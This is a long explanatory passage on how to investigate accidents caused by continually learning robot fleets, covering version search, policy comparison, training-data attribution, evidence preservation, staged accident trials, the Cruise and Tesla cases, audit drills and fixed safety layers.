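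For an accident, it often makes sense to search backwards from the version that acted. *Finding Regressions in Projects under Version Control Systems* (2017) tests a "multiplying search", which steps back by growing distances until it reaches a good version. The search found the most recent change from good to bad in 86% of cases, compared with 29% for halving. Starting from version 66, the engineer would test 65, 64, 62 and 58, find that 58 is good, and then test 60 and 61 to identify 62 as the version where the current fault began. She would find the earlier episode from version 30 only in the wider survey.

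### Where two versions disagree

Once the engineer has two versions to compare, she needs to know how their behaviour differs. A programmer can read the lines of code that changed, and Wang and Hong have a language model read them during the search. But the change from version 61 to version 62 is a long list of slightly altered numbers, so the engineer has to compare what the two policies do.

*I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) presents DISAGREEMENTS, an algorithm that compares two policies by finding situations where they would act differently. One policy, the leader, acts in a simulated world, and at every step the algorithm checks what the other policy would do. When the two actions differ, the algorithm lets the other policy take over for a few steps, records where it ends up, then returns to the point of disagreement and continues with the leader. Afterwards the two policies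 swap roles, because the leader determines which situations come up.

This can produce thousands of disagreements, many of them trivial, such as passing a car on the left rather than the right. The algorithm therefore ranks each one by its consequences:

Im = |V(s_L) − V(s_D)|

Here s_L and s_D are the states that the leader and the other policy reach, and V is the sum of the two policies' ratings of a state. A person then watches short clips of the top five.

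Amitai and Amir showed 74 people pairs of programs that played Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river, and asked which program played better. For all three pairs, people who saw where the programs disagreed chose correctly significantly more often than people who saw a separate summary of each program. In a second study, 45 people had to identify the dominant traits of simulated drivers, and the advantage of seeing disagreements was much less consistent.

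The algorithm needs some changes before it can compare two versions of a robot's policy. It requires policies that always choose the same action in the same state, and it treats any difference as a disagreement. The engineer would have to give both versions of a VLA the same starting noise. They would also have to set a minimum distance for a disagreement, because the two versions would almost never output the same 30 target positions. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests a way to judge that minimum. It measures how much policies from separate runs of the same training method differ on a shared set of states.

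The ranking is harder to transfer. A fleet's critic could supply V, but if it was trained only on task success, it may rate a path that passes close to a customer as highly as one that doesn't. The engineer would do better to rank disagreements by something she cares about, such as how far the robot stays from people.

A summary in words can be quicker to use than clips. *BXRL* (2026) compares action probabilities across situations and illustrates its intended result with a driving policy. To cause fewer collisions, the policy must shift from speeding up to slowing down when the car ahead is close. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) had a language model read 30 pairs of records from a software agent before and after training. The model preferred the trained agent in 25 pairs, but a separate count showed that tool errors had risen from 5.9 to 8.8 per record. An overall preference can easily hide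 a new fault.

### Which experience taught the robot

A disagreement summary describes a new habit without identifying the experience that taught it. Data attribution estimates which training examples made a model behave as it did. Its best-known tool is the influence function:

Ψ(ẑ, z) = −∇f(ẑ; θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ)

For robot 7, z is one training example and ẑ is the decision at 14:32. The function f measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of swinging left, and ℓ is the training loss, the error that training is meant to reduce. θ stands for the model's parameters. ∇ means a gradient, a list showing how much a quantity changes when each parameter changes slightly, and ᵀ means that the two lists are multiplied item by item and the products added up. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss curves around θ. Where it curves sharply, the rest of the data constrain the parameters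 and one example can move them only a little, so the formula uses the inverse, H⁻¹. The minus sign appears because training moves parameters in the direction that lowers the loss.

If a model has a single parameter, and ∇f is 2, H is 4 and ∇ℓ is −0.6, then Ψ = −2 × ¼ × (−0.6) = 0.3, so giving the example more weight would make a left swing more likely. With 1,000 training examples, removing this one would change f by about −0.3/1,000, or −0.0003.

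An influence function estimates how the model would change if someone removed a training example and trained it again, without actually retraining it. The derivation assumes that the model has a single best set of parameters and that training has reached it, and neither is true of large networks. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) found that for neural networks the estimates often match real retraining poorly. They are much better at predicting how the model would change if it were pushed towards or away from one example while staying close to its present parameters and outputs. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts this reading for language models. An investigator should too, which means concluding that an episode still pulls the policy to the left, rather than making the stronger claim that the arm would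 not have swung left without it.

*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) adapted influence functions to robots that learn from human demonstrations. The method runs the finished policy several times and calculates how much each demonstration influenced each action. It then totals each demonstration's influences, adding those from successful runs and subtracting those from failed ones.

In one test, a robot arm had to pull a book from a shelf, using a different motion if another book lay on top. The training data contained both motions equally often, but horizontal pulls appeared more often with a white background. Against white, the policy often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, and that book fell. The policy succeeded in 44% of 25 trials. CUPID traced the failures to demonstrations of horizontal pulls against white, while a rival method attributed them to the stacked book.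 After retraining on the data CUPID selected, the policy succeeded in 84% of trials. In another test, the researchers shifted the weight inside a bin so that sliding the bin no longer worked, and the policy failed every time. Retraining on CUPID's selection raised the success rate to between 84% and 88%.

These results are good evidence that the method can find a harmful group of demonstrations, because the policy improved when the researchers retrained it. They don't show that the method can single out one demonstration. Agia and colleagues also warn that the scores are noisy when there are few runs, don't account for how demonstrations interact, and take about as much computation as training.

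CUPID's policies were small, but *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made the calculation practical for VLAs with billions of parameters. It compressed the gradients and approximated H⁻¹, which cut the compute for 50 simulated tasks from 8,054.6 to 25.7 GPU-hours. On six real tasks, a policy trained on the best two-thirds of the demonstrations succeeded in 68% of 150 trials, compared with 60% for a policy trained on all of them. That difference could be chance, but training on a random two-thirds gave only 50%, so the scores did carry some information. The 50 simulated tasks covered 9.34 hours of demonstrations, while the invented shop fleet works 128 robot-hours a day. If compute grew in proportion, attributing one version to one day's data would take about 350 GPU-hours.

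### Attribution while the robot keeps learning

Both methods assume a fixed set of training data, but in online learning an example changes the policy, which then collects different examples. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid this feedback loop by analysing one round of training at a time. They study PPO, a common method that alternates between collecting experience with the current policy and training on it. For each record in a round, they check whether its training gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of a chosen target. The target can be the probability of one action in one situation, which is what an investigator of robot 7 would choose.

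In simulated games, driving and walking, using the scores to remove harmful records in each round let the policy match ordinary training in 20% to 67% fewer rounds. Many of the most harmful records had a wrong estimate of how good an action was, so training rewarded a poor action or punished a good one.

They also followed a simulated car as it learned to slow down behind another vehicle. Early in training, the most influential records were those in which slowing down had seemed to help, whatever the traffic. Later, the most influential records came from situations similar to the one in question. Near the end, the influence scores were mostly noise. The same behaviour can therefore have different kinds of causes at different stages of learning, and an investigator who examined only the last round of training before an accident might find no cause.

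Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores lack a clear counterfactual meaning. The scores don't estimate what the policy would have become without a given record. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) define that quantity in *RL-IF* by imagining that one record is removed and all later training is repeated, including the collection of new data. Their estimate follows two effects through the updates. The optimisation effect is the record's effect on later parameters, and the sampling effect is its effect on the experience that later policies collect.

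In a simulated moon landing, some records that looked harmful within one round helped in the long run. Scores from a single round also tended to be too high for records from late in an episode. For robot 7, that would mean scoring the last moments of an attempt too high and the approach that led to them too low.

Liu and colleagues checked their estimates by removing groups of records and retraining two simulated walking robots. The correlation between estimated and real effects was 0.19 for one robot and 0.22 for the other, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for a simpler method. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in rank, which is far too little to attribute a change in behaviour to a particular episode. Leaving out the sampling effect barely changed the result, but the check covered only two rounds, and the researchers say the effect may be larger elsewhere.

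Errors also build up over longer histories. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) identifies the learning rate and the number of training steps as the two factors that govern one main kind of error. Nobody has yet checked whether its findings hold for reinforcement learning. For now, attribution can give an engineer a list of episodes to examine, but she needs other evidence before concluding that any of them caused the change in behaviour.

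### A cause several versions back

The sampling effect matters most when a behaviour reinforces itself. Suppose the shop's robots are running version 37 at noon, and an arm facing a carton swings left only 10% of the time. Robot 3 happens to swing left several times and succeeds. Training makes left swings slightly more likely, so all sixteen robots try them more often, succeed, and send back more examples.

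If each update raises the odds of a left swing by a tenth, the odds grow from 1 to 9 at version 37 to about 1.76 to 1 at version 66:

(1/9) × 1.1²⁹ ≈ 1.76

Version 66 would then swing left about 64% of the time, as in the invented carton test. No single update would have changed that rate much. The last one would have raised it by about 2 percentage points, and the engineer would need some 7,400 trials per version to detect the change. Attribution over the last round would point to recent left swings by many robots, but the habit itself caused those swings. It would have started with robot 3's successes nearly two and a half hours earlier, none of which looked like a fault at the time.

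The engineer can work backwards if the server recorded which episodes went into each update, and which robot and version produced each episode. At about 16 new episodes per update, the 29 updates contain about 460, and she could pick out those in which an arm passed a carton. But the cause may be older if the server also trains on earlier recordings, as in Learning While Deploying, because a months-old demonstration can keep pushing the policy in the same direction.

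The order of events alone doesn't prove that robot 3 started the habit of swinging left. To test this, the engineer can go back to version 37 and repeat the training several times with robot 3's episodes and several times without them, because results can vary between runs. If left swings stay common without those episodes, something else was sufficient to cause the habit.

If left swings become rarer, robot 3's episodes mattered, but the measured difference is probably smaller than their full effect. The retraining still uses everything the fleet recorded after noon, including left swings the robots might never have tried without robot 3's success. To measure the full effect, the engineer would have to let each retrained policy collect its own experience, which she can do only in a simulated shop or with new customers on another day.

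## Investigating an incident

Replaying a decision or comparing two versions requires evidence that the shop could destroy within minutes of the accident, often just by restarting the robot. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) presents a draft procedure for robots that work among people, with four stages: gathering information, analysing the facts, drawing conclusions and, if necessary, making changes. It has no step for saving a policy that is about to change, so the investigation of robot 7's accident needs extra work at the start. The table gives a suggested order.

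| When | Step | Who |
|---|---|---|
| First minutes | Help the customer; stop robot 7's motors but leave its computer on | Shop staff |
| Immediately afterwards | Block updates to robot 7; save its rolling buffer | Shop staff |
| First hour | Copy the robot's memory and logs; stop the server deleting versions and training data | Maker's engineer |
| Same day | Photograph the scene; interview witnesses; collect security-camera footage | Investigator |
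| First week | Build a timeline; replay the decision | Investigator and engineer |
| Following weeks | Test rival causes; report | Investigator and engineer |

### The first hour

On many robots, the emergency-stop button cuts power to the motors and leaves the computer running. Switching off the computer too would erase whatever robot 7 holds only in working memory, possibly including the past frames that shaped its decision.

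Robot 7 would normally load the newest version as soon as its episode ended, so staff could replace version 66 by ending the episode. The server should have its own copy of version 66, but keeping the robot's copy lets the engineer check that the two match. Staff also shouldn't restart the control program, because a system like Collective Experience Learning then discards the unfinished episode.

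The engineer copies the robot's memory, logs, settings and calibration, and measures the difference between its clock and the server's. She calculates a hash of each copy and sends the hashes to someone outside the company, so that nobody can later swap a file unnoticed.

On the server, preserving the training data is more urgent than preserving the saved versions. If the server keeps successful episodes from only about the most recent 50 minutes of each robot's work, the last episodes that shaped version 66 could be gone by about 15:15 unless they are also archived.

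She should also save the other fifteen robots' recordings, since some of those robots may have passed similar shelves without an accident. A poor record for robot 7 would not prove that something had gone wrong with it that day, because robots can differ in how often they succeed. In the 9,834 episodes traced in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, two robots succeeded in most of their attempts and two others failed in most of theirs. Gaps in the recordings can also be misread, because blank stretches in those traces include resets and operators' breaks.

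### Witness accounts

People can forget what a robot did within minutes. For *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* (2021), Webb, Dumitru and colleagues interviewed 22 people online, each playing the neighbour of an elderly woman called Rose. In the story, the neighbour finds Rose on the floor with her care robot nearby, and the robot says that it can't connect to the internet. Minutes later, the interviewer asked what they had seen and done. Several participants didn't mention the robot speaking or moving closer, even when the interviewer asked about it directly. A real accident might leave a stronger impression than the drawings they saw on a screen, but real witnesses also wait longer to be interviewed.

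The investigator should talk to the customer and the staff separately, on the same day, and before showing them any footage. It makes sense to start with open questions and then ask what people were doing to the robot. Winfield and Winkle's paper cites a Finnish study of 25 severe accidents with robots and similar machines, in which only about 20% happened during undisturbed automatic operation. If an employee had just reached past robot 7 to straighten a carton, the log might not show it.

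### Testing rival causes

The draft procedure examines the facts using why-because analysis, a method that Peter Ladkin and others developed for complex systems. Investigators list what happened and what should have happened but didn't. They put the accident at the top of a diagram and work down through its causes. For each link, they ask whether the effect would still have happened without the cause.

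Winfield and colleagues work through an invented accident in which Rose climbs on a chair, slips and falls, and her robot raises no alarm. Their diagram puts two accidents at the top, the fall and the failure to raise the alarm. The robot had no part in the fall. It raised no alarm because Rose was too far away for it to hear her, disinfectant had damaged its sensors, and it had lost its connection to the hub that linked it to the home's other sensors. Rose also wasn't wearing her alarm bracelet, but it needed the same hub and wouldn't have worked. An investigator who asked only whether the robot had knocked Rose over would have missed the reasons the alarm failed.

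The accident in the invented shop also has two parts to explain, why the arm knocked the bottle and why the safety program failed to prevent it. The carton test addresses the first. For the second, suppose the measured joint positions show that the gripper reached the bottle at target 18. The safety program stopped the arm only after target 22, when a person was within its limit of 0.4 metres. Suppose also that a limit of 0.6 metres would have stopped the arm at target 12, leaving the bottle on the shelf. The shorter limit would then be a cause of the accident, even though the program worked as its designers intended.

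Before the replays begin, the investigator should list the other possible causes, including any that would embarrass the company paying for the replays. Here they might include a worn gripper, a badly aligned camera, a wet label or a customer who had just moved the bottle. The final report should include the evidence against each cause and the investigator's level of confidence.

### Saving evidence and sending a fix

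The other fifteen robots may have the same habit, so the shop needs a fix quickly. But with every new version, the robots behave less as they did during the incident, and continued training overwrites the server's working data.

Copying removes most of this conflict, because a saved version 66 stays the same however much the fleet learns afterwards. Robot 7 is harder to preserve. Its joints wear and its cameras shift with use, so the shop should take it out of service. The training software's state also changes constantly, so the server has to pause long enough to save the policy, the critic and the running averages from the same moment.

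How long a fix can wait depends on the danger. Suppose the server takes an hour to copy its data, and the robots keep working during that time. If they meet a similar arrangement of bottles ten times in an eight-hour day, they will meet it about 1.25 times in that hour. If the chance of knocking a bottle over is 1 in 200 each time, the chance of another falling bottle during the copying is about 0.6%. If it is 1 in 5, the chance is about 24%, and the shop should stop the robots until the copying is done.

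A shop loses little if its robots stop restocking for an hour, but a hospital might not be able to stop robots that deliver urgent medicines. The hospital's supplier might have to send a fix before the copying is complete, and it should then record exactly what it overwrote.

The maker shouldn't rely on further learning to fix the problem, because a version trained on a few more episodes might swing left less often or more often, and nobody would have tested it. The maker could keep the robots away from crowded shelves or lengthen the safety program's limit, neither of which changes the policy. It could also return to an older version after checking how that version behaves in the recorded scene and in many ordinary ones. Where the AI Act's incident rules apply, the maker may have to tell the authorities first.

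### Staged accidents

Researchers in RoboTIPS, a British project that develops the ethical black box, have rehearsed parts of this work. *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) describes the plan for the project's first mock accident. Volunteers would act out the accident while a real robot generated the log. A separate team would then have one day to work out what had happened, using the log and written testimony.

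The project ran a pilot in April 2022, acting out Rose's story with a Pepper robot, a small humanoid on wheels. Five colleagues played the victim, neighbour, paramedic, cleaner and house manager. Two investigators from Oxford, who knew nothing of the scenario, inspected the scene and the robot, interviewed everyone and read the log. According to Winfield's blog, they correctly worked out the robot's part by comparing the log with testimony that was "not always reliable". The project repeated the scenario with new investigators that July, and they also reached the right answer (RoboTIPS, 2025).

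A second scenario, in June 2023, was about a girl's unhealthy attachment to a robot dog whose behaviour changed after a software virus infected it. For ethical reasons, the researchers staged only the investigation. The investigators used testimony and the log to find out why the dog had misbehaved.

#### The exoskeleton trial

The third scenario has the most detailed published account. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes how five student volunteers acted out two accidents in a mock warehouse in February 2024. One volunteer played Paul and wore a powered exoskeleton that helps its wearer lift boxes. The others played his co-worker Mike, a second supervisor, a senior manager and a paramedic, and one of the researchers played the manufacturer's expert.

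In the story, Paul and Mike scuffle and Mike falls. Paul then goes back to work alone, against his manager's advice, and a box falls on his face. Paul says the exoskeleton stopped responding and kept him from protecting himself. The manager thinks Paul was upset and made a wrong movement. The paramedic can't move Paul's injured arm because the exoskeleton has gone stiff. Anyone who sets up an emergency stop should therefore also plan how to free a person from the stopped machine.

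The exoskeleton's log stored 12 values every second. Half were muscle-sensor readings and the decisions based on them, and half were the position, torque and temperature of the elbows. A minor fault that day kept the muscle-sensor data from reaching the log. The two investigators inspected the scene, interviewed all six participants and then read the remaining log data.

They couldn't tell whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no arm movement by the exoskeleton at the time of the scuffle, which counted in Paul's favour, but they had low confidence in this finding without the muscle data. The log also had only one reading a second, so it could have missed a quick shove.

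The investigators were highly confident about the second accident. Every value in the log fell to zero when Paul was hurt, so they concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power. The organisers had in fact disconnected it. Paul's and his manager's accounts were both plausible, and the log helped the investigators decide in favour of Paul's. They recommended a design that can't freeze under load when the power fails, and an alarm for failed muscle sensors.

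Winfield and colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of the power loss, but this seems too strong. As emerged in the discussion afterwards, a row of zeros could equally mean that the recorder had failed. Paul's testimony made a power failure the better explanation, but the log alone could not establish it. The paper therefore recommends a regular "heartbeat" entry to show that the robot is switched on and working.

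The investigators, neither of whom was an expert on exoskeletons, also found the log hard to read. They wanted graphs of each value over time and a way to play the data back. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes suitable tools, including a slider for moving through a recorded run and a three-dimensional reconstruction of the robot's posture. Someone investigating robot 7 would need similar tools, because most people would understand little from a table of 30 target positions.

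Afterwards, the investigators thought they should have read the log before the interviews so they could ask more specific questions. They also warned that a log can be persuasive and misleading because it records only part of what happened. Webb, Jirotka and colleagues similarly argue in *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots* that investigators shouldn't treat a robot's account of its own actions as neutral. In the shop, one investigator could take the first accounts while another reads the log. The two could then return together to ask the witnesses specific questions.

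#### What the trials can establish

These trials show that investigating an accident with a robot's log is feasible, but not how effective it is. In UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, Winfield argued that without a recorder it is "more or less impossible" to find out what a robot was doing before an accident, and why. To test that claim, the project would have needed other teams to investigate the same accidents without the log, but its published accounts mention no such teams. The trials also used only three scenarios, and the organisers had written the causes into them.

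The 2020 plan excluded the project's own researchers from the investigating team, but Carl Macrae, who led the exoskeleton investigation, co-wrote both that plan and the draft procedure. The trial therefore can't show how well a team new to the method would do. His involvement doesn't make the findings wrong, since he is an expert on accident investigation and the investigators weren't briefed on the scenario.

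No published trial in the series included a robot that kept learning. The Pepper robot followed a predefined behaviour, so investigators never had to identify which model version it was running or recover one that a server had replaced.

### Cruise and Tesla

After real accidents, investigators may also struggle to get the evidence from the company that holds it. Two cases involving cars illustrate this, though nobody has shown that either car's software was learning on the road.

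On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car also hit her and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars and accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging.

Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a California regulator. By the morning after the crash, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, including some who briefed officials that day. The employees giving the briefings planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself", so they didn't mention the dragging aloud. In three of the briefings, a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing the video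 clearly and in full. NHTSA received a copy within hours, but journalists saw only a version that stopped just before Cruise's car hit the woman.

According to the report, Cruise's leaders were fixated on correcting news stories that blamed their car for the first collision. The report also criticized the company's "passive, nontransparent approach" to its regulators (Fortune, 2024). In November 2024, Cruise admitted to giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). It agreed to pay $500,000 in a deal that let it avoid prosecution if it met certain conditions for three years (Claims Journal, 2024).

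Cruise had an excellent record of the crash but failed to properly tell people what it contained. The maker of robot 7 should state the main facts in writing, such as "the arm knocked the bottle and stopped 0.7 seconds into the movement", rather than rely on officials to spot them in a video. It should also keep a list of the files it shows or sends to each person, because even a forensic review could not establish which video Cruise had shown California's vehicle regulator.

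The outcome of *Benavides v. Tesla* depended partly on whether the company still had the record. In April 2019 in Key Largo, Florida, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction and hit a parked car that Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside. The crash killed Benavides Leon and seriously injured Angulo. The driver had been looking for his dropped phone.

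The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the car had sent a file of crash data to Tesla within minutes and then deleted its own copy. Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it couldn't find the data. An expert working for the victims recovered it from the car's computer, and Tesla then acknowledged that it had a copy on its servers. The company denied deliberately hiding the data. Also in August 2025, a federal jury held Tesla one third responsible and awarded about $243 million against it, most of it as punishment. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

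Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, but that helps only if the company finds it or someone else can prove it exists. If robot 7 sent an independent notary the name and hash of every file it uploaded, the customer's lawyer would know what to ask for.

### When nobody publishes a log

Videos of humanoid robots made by the Chinese company Unitree show how little an outsider can establish without a log. In July 2025 REK, a company that stages robot fights, posted footage of its Unitree H1 thrashing while it hung from a stand. REK said it had started a whole-body policy while the robot's feet were off the ground. This is plausible, because a policy trained to balance would make corrections that had no effect, and might then make larger and larger ones.

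But the video could look much the same if a joint sensor had failed, an operator had sent the wrong command, or someone had loaded the policy with the wrong settings. Investigators could use a log of sensor readings and commands to distinguish these causes in minutes. With only the footage, an outsider has to take the owner's word or guess.

Outsiders may not hear about smaller accidents at all. Winfield and Winkle mention a security robot that bruised a child's leg in a shopping mall, a case they knew of only because a national newspaper had reported it.

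### Who should investigate

A robot's maker can start investigating within minutes. Its engineers know the software, have the simulator and can run version 66 without asking anyone's permission. They also have an interest in finding that the customer leaned in or the shop overfilled the shelf.

An independent body is easier to trust and can look at more than one organisation. It might ask whether the shop crowded its shelves, whether the maker set the safety limit too short and whether a regulator should have noticed. But national investigations often take months or years, and an outside team still needs help with unfamiliar technology. After the Tempe crash, the American investigators relied on Uber to play back its own sensor data.

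A company can also pay outsiders to investigate. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which had unlimited access to its staff and files, reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. The report was not a whitewash, but the firm didn't interview the regulators who had accused Cruise of misleading them, and it left technical safety to others. Smith (2024), a law professor, noted that General Motors was also a client of the firm, and that the report described Cruise's internal discussions at length but contained nothing about those at General Motors. Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution* reports that officials gave Cruise credit for the timely investigation, so a company can benefit from commissioning one.

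The purpose of an investigation also affects how its evidence may be used. In aviation, investigators collect evidence to prevent future accidents, and the rules restrict its use for punishment or legal claims so that people will speak openly. A shop assistant might admit to ignoring a warning light on robot 7 if her employer couldn't use the admission against her. The injured customer still needs evidence for her claim, so she should have access to the robot's original records even if the assistant's interview stays confidential.

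No national body could investigate every minor accident. England's health service receives over 2 million reports of safety incidents a year, and about 50,000 of those incidents cause moderate to severe harm or death. Winfield and colleagues point out that hospitals and airlines carry out most routine investigations themselves. A sensible division for robots would have the maker investigate minor accidents, provided it deposits hashes of the evidence elsewhere, and an independent body investigate serious injuries. That body would also need a way to check, before anyone is hurt, that the maker's records are good enough.

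### An audit drill

One way to check is to have an auditor choose 30 past actions at random and demand a full reconstruction of each. The maker shouldn't know in advance which actions the auditor will choose.

The auditor should pick a robot and a second of its working time at random, because sampling from the saved records would miss every action the robot failed to record. If the auditor picks robot 12 at 10:41:07 last Tuesday and the log has a gap there, the maker has failed that reconstruction.

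To pass, the maker must produce the policy version whose hash matches the one in the log. It must supply the inputs, the adaptation state and the starting noise, then rerun the decision and reproduce the recorded action chunk within a tolerance fixed beforehand. It must also show who or what was in control, what the safety program did and how the arm actually moved. If a human was steering, the maker should reconstruct the operator's commands instead of the policy's. An engineer who didn't build the system should be able to do all this within a set time, such as one working day per action.

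Suppose the maker can really reconstruct only 90% of its robots' actions. The chance that it passes all 30 tests is:

0.9³⁰ ≈ 4.2%

Thirty successes without a failure therefore support a true rate above 90.5% (0.05^(1/30)), at 95% confidence. If the maker fails once, the limit drops to about 85%. Supporting a rate above 99% would take 299 successes without a failure, so a drill of 30 can reveal poor record-keeping but can't show that records are almost never missing.

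The result applies only to the period from which the auditor drew the actions. If the shop deletes images after a week, the maker can't rerun anything older, and the auditor should report that limit. The results of a drill limited to one quiet Tuesday also wouldn't apply to a Saturday when the network failed.

Most of the 30 actions will be uneventful because robots spend most of their time doing ordinary work, so the auditor should draw a second set of 30 from safety stops, human takeovers, restarts and network faults. The maker might pass the first drill and still fail this one, since a crash or restart can interrupt the recording just when an investigator would need it.

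## Limiting how a robot learns so that it stays explainable

A maker that fails the audit drill could keep better records or publish fewer versions. The server in the invented shop publishes 96 versions a day only because someone set it to refresh every five minutes. A slower schedule, or no learning at all, would make the robots easier to explain but delay improvements and corrections.

### Four learning regimes

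The table uses the sixteen invented robots and assumes that the shop opens every day.

| Regime | Versions a year | What becomes traceable | What the shop gives up | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning after release | 1 | Every decision, to one policy | Any improvement without a new product release | Handling medicines or heavy loads |
| Tested monthly releases | 12 | A change in behaviour, to a release with a test report | Up to a month before a correction arrives | Work among customers or patients |
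| Continuous fleet updates | 35,040 | A decision, if the log names the version and the server saved it | Time to test each version on real robots | Sorting parcels behind a barrier, restocking at night |
| Separate learning on each robot | 560,640 | A robot's new habit, to its own experience | The other robots' experience | Housework |

If learning ends at release, an explanation that an engineer tested in January still holds in June for the same scene and adaptation state. But other software on the robot will change. Sjoerd van der Zwaan argues that security patches and compiler fixes have made it unrealistic to approve software once and freeze it. His company sells tools for repeating approval checks, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but his point about patches is sound, because a new numerical library could slightly alter the output of a policy that nobody has retrained.

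With monthly releases, the server can keep training all month while the robots run the last version that passed its tests. Investigators can then compare two releases instead of thousands of versions. However, a fleet like SOP's can improve noticeably within hours, and a shop on a monthly schedule might wait weeks for that improvement. If a release turns out to be dangerous, the maker can restrict where the robots work until the next one is ready.

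Continuous updates make most sense where the goods change daily and a mistake means only a dropped carton. Having each robot learn separately suits homes, because each home has its own layout and residents may not want recordings to leave the building. It also leaves fewer episodes to search for the cause of a behavior. In the invented case of the left-swinging habit, the 29 updates drew on about 460 episodes from sixteen robots, while a robot learning alone would have had about 29 episodes. However, that robot would learn more slowly, and its corrections would not reach the others.

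### Restricting what an update can change

A maker can limit each update to a robot that keeps learning, for example by training only part of the network. If the image encoder stays frozen, versions 1 and 96 convert the same picture into the same numbers, so any difference between their movements must arise later in the network. But learning can't repair a fault in the frozen part. If the encoder barely distinguishes a clear bottle from the shelf behind it, further training of the action expert may not help much.

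A method called LoRA leaves the original parameters alone and adds a small correction to them:

W′ = W + BA

W is a table of original parameters, and B and A are two much thinner tables whose product, BA, is a correction with the same shape as W. If W has 2,048 rows and columns, it holds about 4.2 million numbers. With 16 columns in B and 16 rows in A, those two tables hold only 65,536 in total, though such a small correction may still change the robot's behaviour a lot. An engineer can remove BA to get the released policy back exactly, then rerun the accident. If the arm no longer swings left, what the robots learned after release contributed to the swing.

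Systems such as SOP already change versions only between episodes. A maker could go further and load new versions only before the shop opens each day, so that the date alone would normally identify the policy a robot was using. The robots then couldn't use anything the fleet learned during the day until the next day.

The maker can also limit how far each update moves the policy's behaviour. Schulman and colleagues introduced a widely used limit of this kind in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015). It restricts the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For any one input, D also limits the change in the probability of a movement A:

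|P_new(A) − P_old(A)| ≤ √(D/2)

If D is at most 0.0002, the chance of a left swing can change by at most 1 percentage point. But training software usually limits the average of D over many inputs. If crowded shelves make up 1% of those inputs and all the change happens there, D on crowded shelves could reach 0.02, and the chance of a left swing there could change by up to 10 percentage points.

Small updates also add up. In the invented case, the chance of a left swing rose from 10% to 64%, although no single update raised it by more than about 2.4 points. A limit of 3 points per update would have allowed every one. The maker therefore needs a second limit on how far the robot's behavior can drift from a version the maker has tested. If it had tested version 37 and allowed the chance of a left swing to change by 10 points from there, version 46 would have broken the limit at 12:45, well before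 the accident. The same limit would also block a useful new habit until somebody had tested it.

### A fixed safety layer

Even with these limits, an engineer can't predict the policy's next movement with certainty. A safety layer makes such prediction less important. This separate program checks each command before it reaches the motors, and learning never alters it. Lui Sha proposed a similar division in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), in which a complicated controller normally runs the system and a simple one that engineers can verify takes over when the system approaches the edge of its safe range.

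French machine-safety experts describe a factory example in UNM's *Guide pratique sur la notion d'IA* (2025). An AI system plans how a robot reaches for loose parts in a bin, but it cannot change the arm's speed or acceleration or extend its range of movement. They conclude that the maker should protect operators just as it would around a similar robot without AI. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires that a self-evolving control system never take a machine beyond its defined task and movement space.

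A robot in a shop also has to respond to people. A control barrier function is a rule that keeps a system inside a safe region, and a simple one for robot 7 would limit the gripper's speed towards a person:

v ≤ α(d − d_min) − w

Here v is the gripper's speed towards the person, d is the distance between them, d_min is the smallest distance allowed, w is the speed at which the person might approach, and α sets how sharply the arm slows down. Suppose d_min is 0.4 metres and α is 2 per second. If the person stands still, the gripper may approach at 1 metre per second from 0.9 metres away, but at only 0.2 metres per second from 0.5 metres. If the person might lean in at 0.5 metres per second, the gripper must stop approaching at 0.65 metres and back away at any shorter distance. The safety layer changes the policy's command only as much as the rule requires.

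Engineers can prove that this rule keeps d above d_min. The gap, d − d_min, can shrink no faster than at a rate proportional to its size, so it never reaches zero. The proof assumes that the arm starts outside the limit and can obey the rule immediately, that the person moves no faster than w, and that the measured distance is correct.

The layer's rule explains why it stopped the arm. In the invented accident, Robot 7's safety program used a simpler rule than the one above and stopped the arm when a person came within 0.4 metres. "The arm stopped because you were within 0.4 metres" is therefore a faithful explanation, which anyone can check against the recorded distance. The same explanation remains valid for later versions of the policy, because the rule does not change.

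The engineer cannot learn from the layer why the arm tried to move towards the customer. The layer receives target positions without the reasons for them, so the engineer still needs version 66, its inputs and the carton test.

The layer also prevents only the harms its rules cover. In the invented accident, the gripper hit the bottle before the customer came within 0.4 metres, so the rule didn't protect the bottle. The maker can't add a rule against touching objects, since a restocking robot has to touch them. But the maker can treat a rise in stops as a warning. If the layer stopped the arm twice per thousand attempts last week and six times this week, the policy may be getting worse even though nobody has been hurt.

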